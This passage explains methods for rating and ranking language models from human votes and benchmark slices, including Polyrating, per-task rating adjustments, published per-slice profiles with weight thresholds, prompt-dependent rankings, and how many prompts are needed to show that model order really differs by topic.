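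With 10,000 human votes, adding results from MixEval-Hard cut the number of votes needed for the same quality of prediction by 41%. Using votes from other tasks cut the number needed for a new task by 38% to 77%. But the aim was to predict human votes, so correct answers mattered only as far as they helped with that. If voters often preferred wrong answers on some topic, a successful fit would reproduce that preference. *Polyrating* can help the bank estimate letter ratings with fewer votes, but it doesn't determine how much correct calculations should count.

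Giving each model an overall rating plus an adjustment for each task makes ratings on different tasks easier to compare. Arena used to fix the rating of Mixtral 8x7B at 1114 on every task. Mixtral was relatively weak in Chinese, so this made 97 of 114 models appear to gain points there. Using adjustments instead, Dekoninck and colleagues found that 67 gained, and that only models from Chinese developers gained by a significant amount. But the adjustments are still relative, like any rating based on comparisons.

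### Publishing a profile

The bank could publish each model's results separately instead of combining the slices. Model A gets 80% of calculations right and would win 64% of comparisons with letters by the bank's staff, while B gets 70% right and would win 81%. If one model led on both measures, the bank could choose it without setting weights.

When the slices rank A and B differently, the bank can report which weights would change the decision. With these figures, A has a higher weighted average than B only if calculations get more than about 63% of the weight. Managers can discuss whether accuracy matters that much without first agreeing on an exact weight. That threshold still depends on the choice of opponent.

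Voting methods can use weights too. Rofin and colleagues let users give each group of tasks the same total weight. This would keep mathematics from dominating a benchmark with ten mathematics tests and one writing test. Gordienko and colleagues suggest counting the ranking from an important metric two or three times. A single-peaked set of rankings stays single-peaked when one is repeated, but an even number of rankings could still lead to ties.

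A profile can also divide prompts much more finely than into two slices. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lets each model's Bradley–Terry strength vary with the prompt, so the models can rank differently on a tax question than on a condolence letter. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) proposes small portfolios of models instead of one global ranking. ONEBench lets a user type a topic such as "immunology", finds related prompts in its pool and ranks the models on those alone.

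Rankings on a narrow topic need enough prompts to distinguish specialization from chance. Ghosh and colleagues compared the overall ranking of models with rankings on 40 topics and on random sets of prompts. With 100 prompts, the average τ with the overall ranking was 0.68 for topics and 0.78 for random sets. About 16% of pairs of models were in a different order for a topic and 11% for a random set, so most of the apparent specialization could have been chance. With 10,000 prompts, the shares were about 4.5% and 1%, which is much better evidence that the order of models differs by topic.

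Users who set their own weights can also choose them badly, or after seeing the results. A developer could quote whichever slice or set of weights puts its model first, and would have many to choose from in a profile with dozens of slices. The bank can guard against this by setting its weights before it tests the models.
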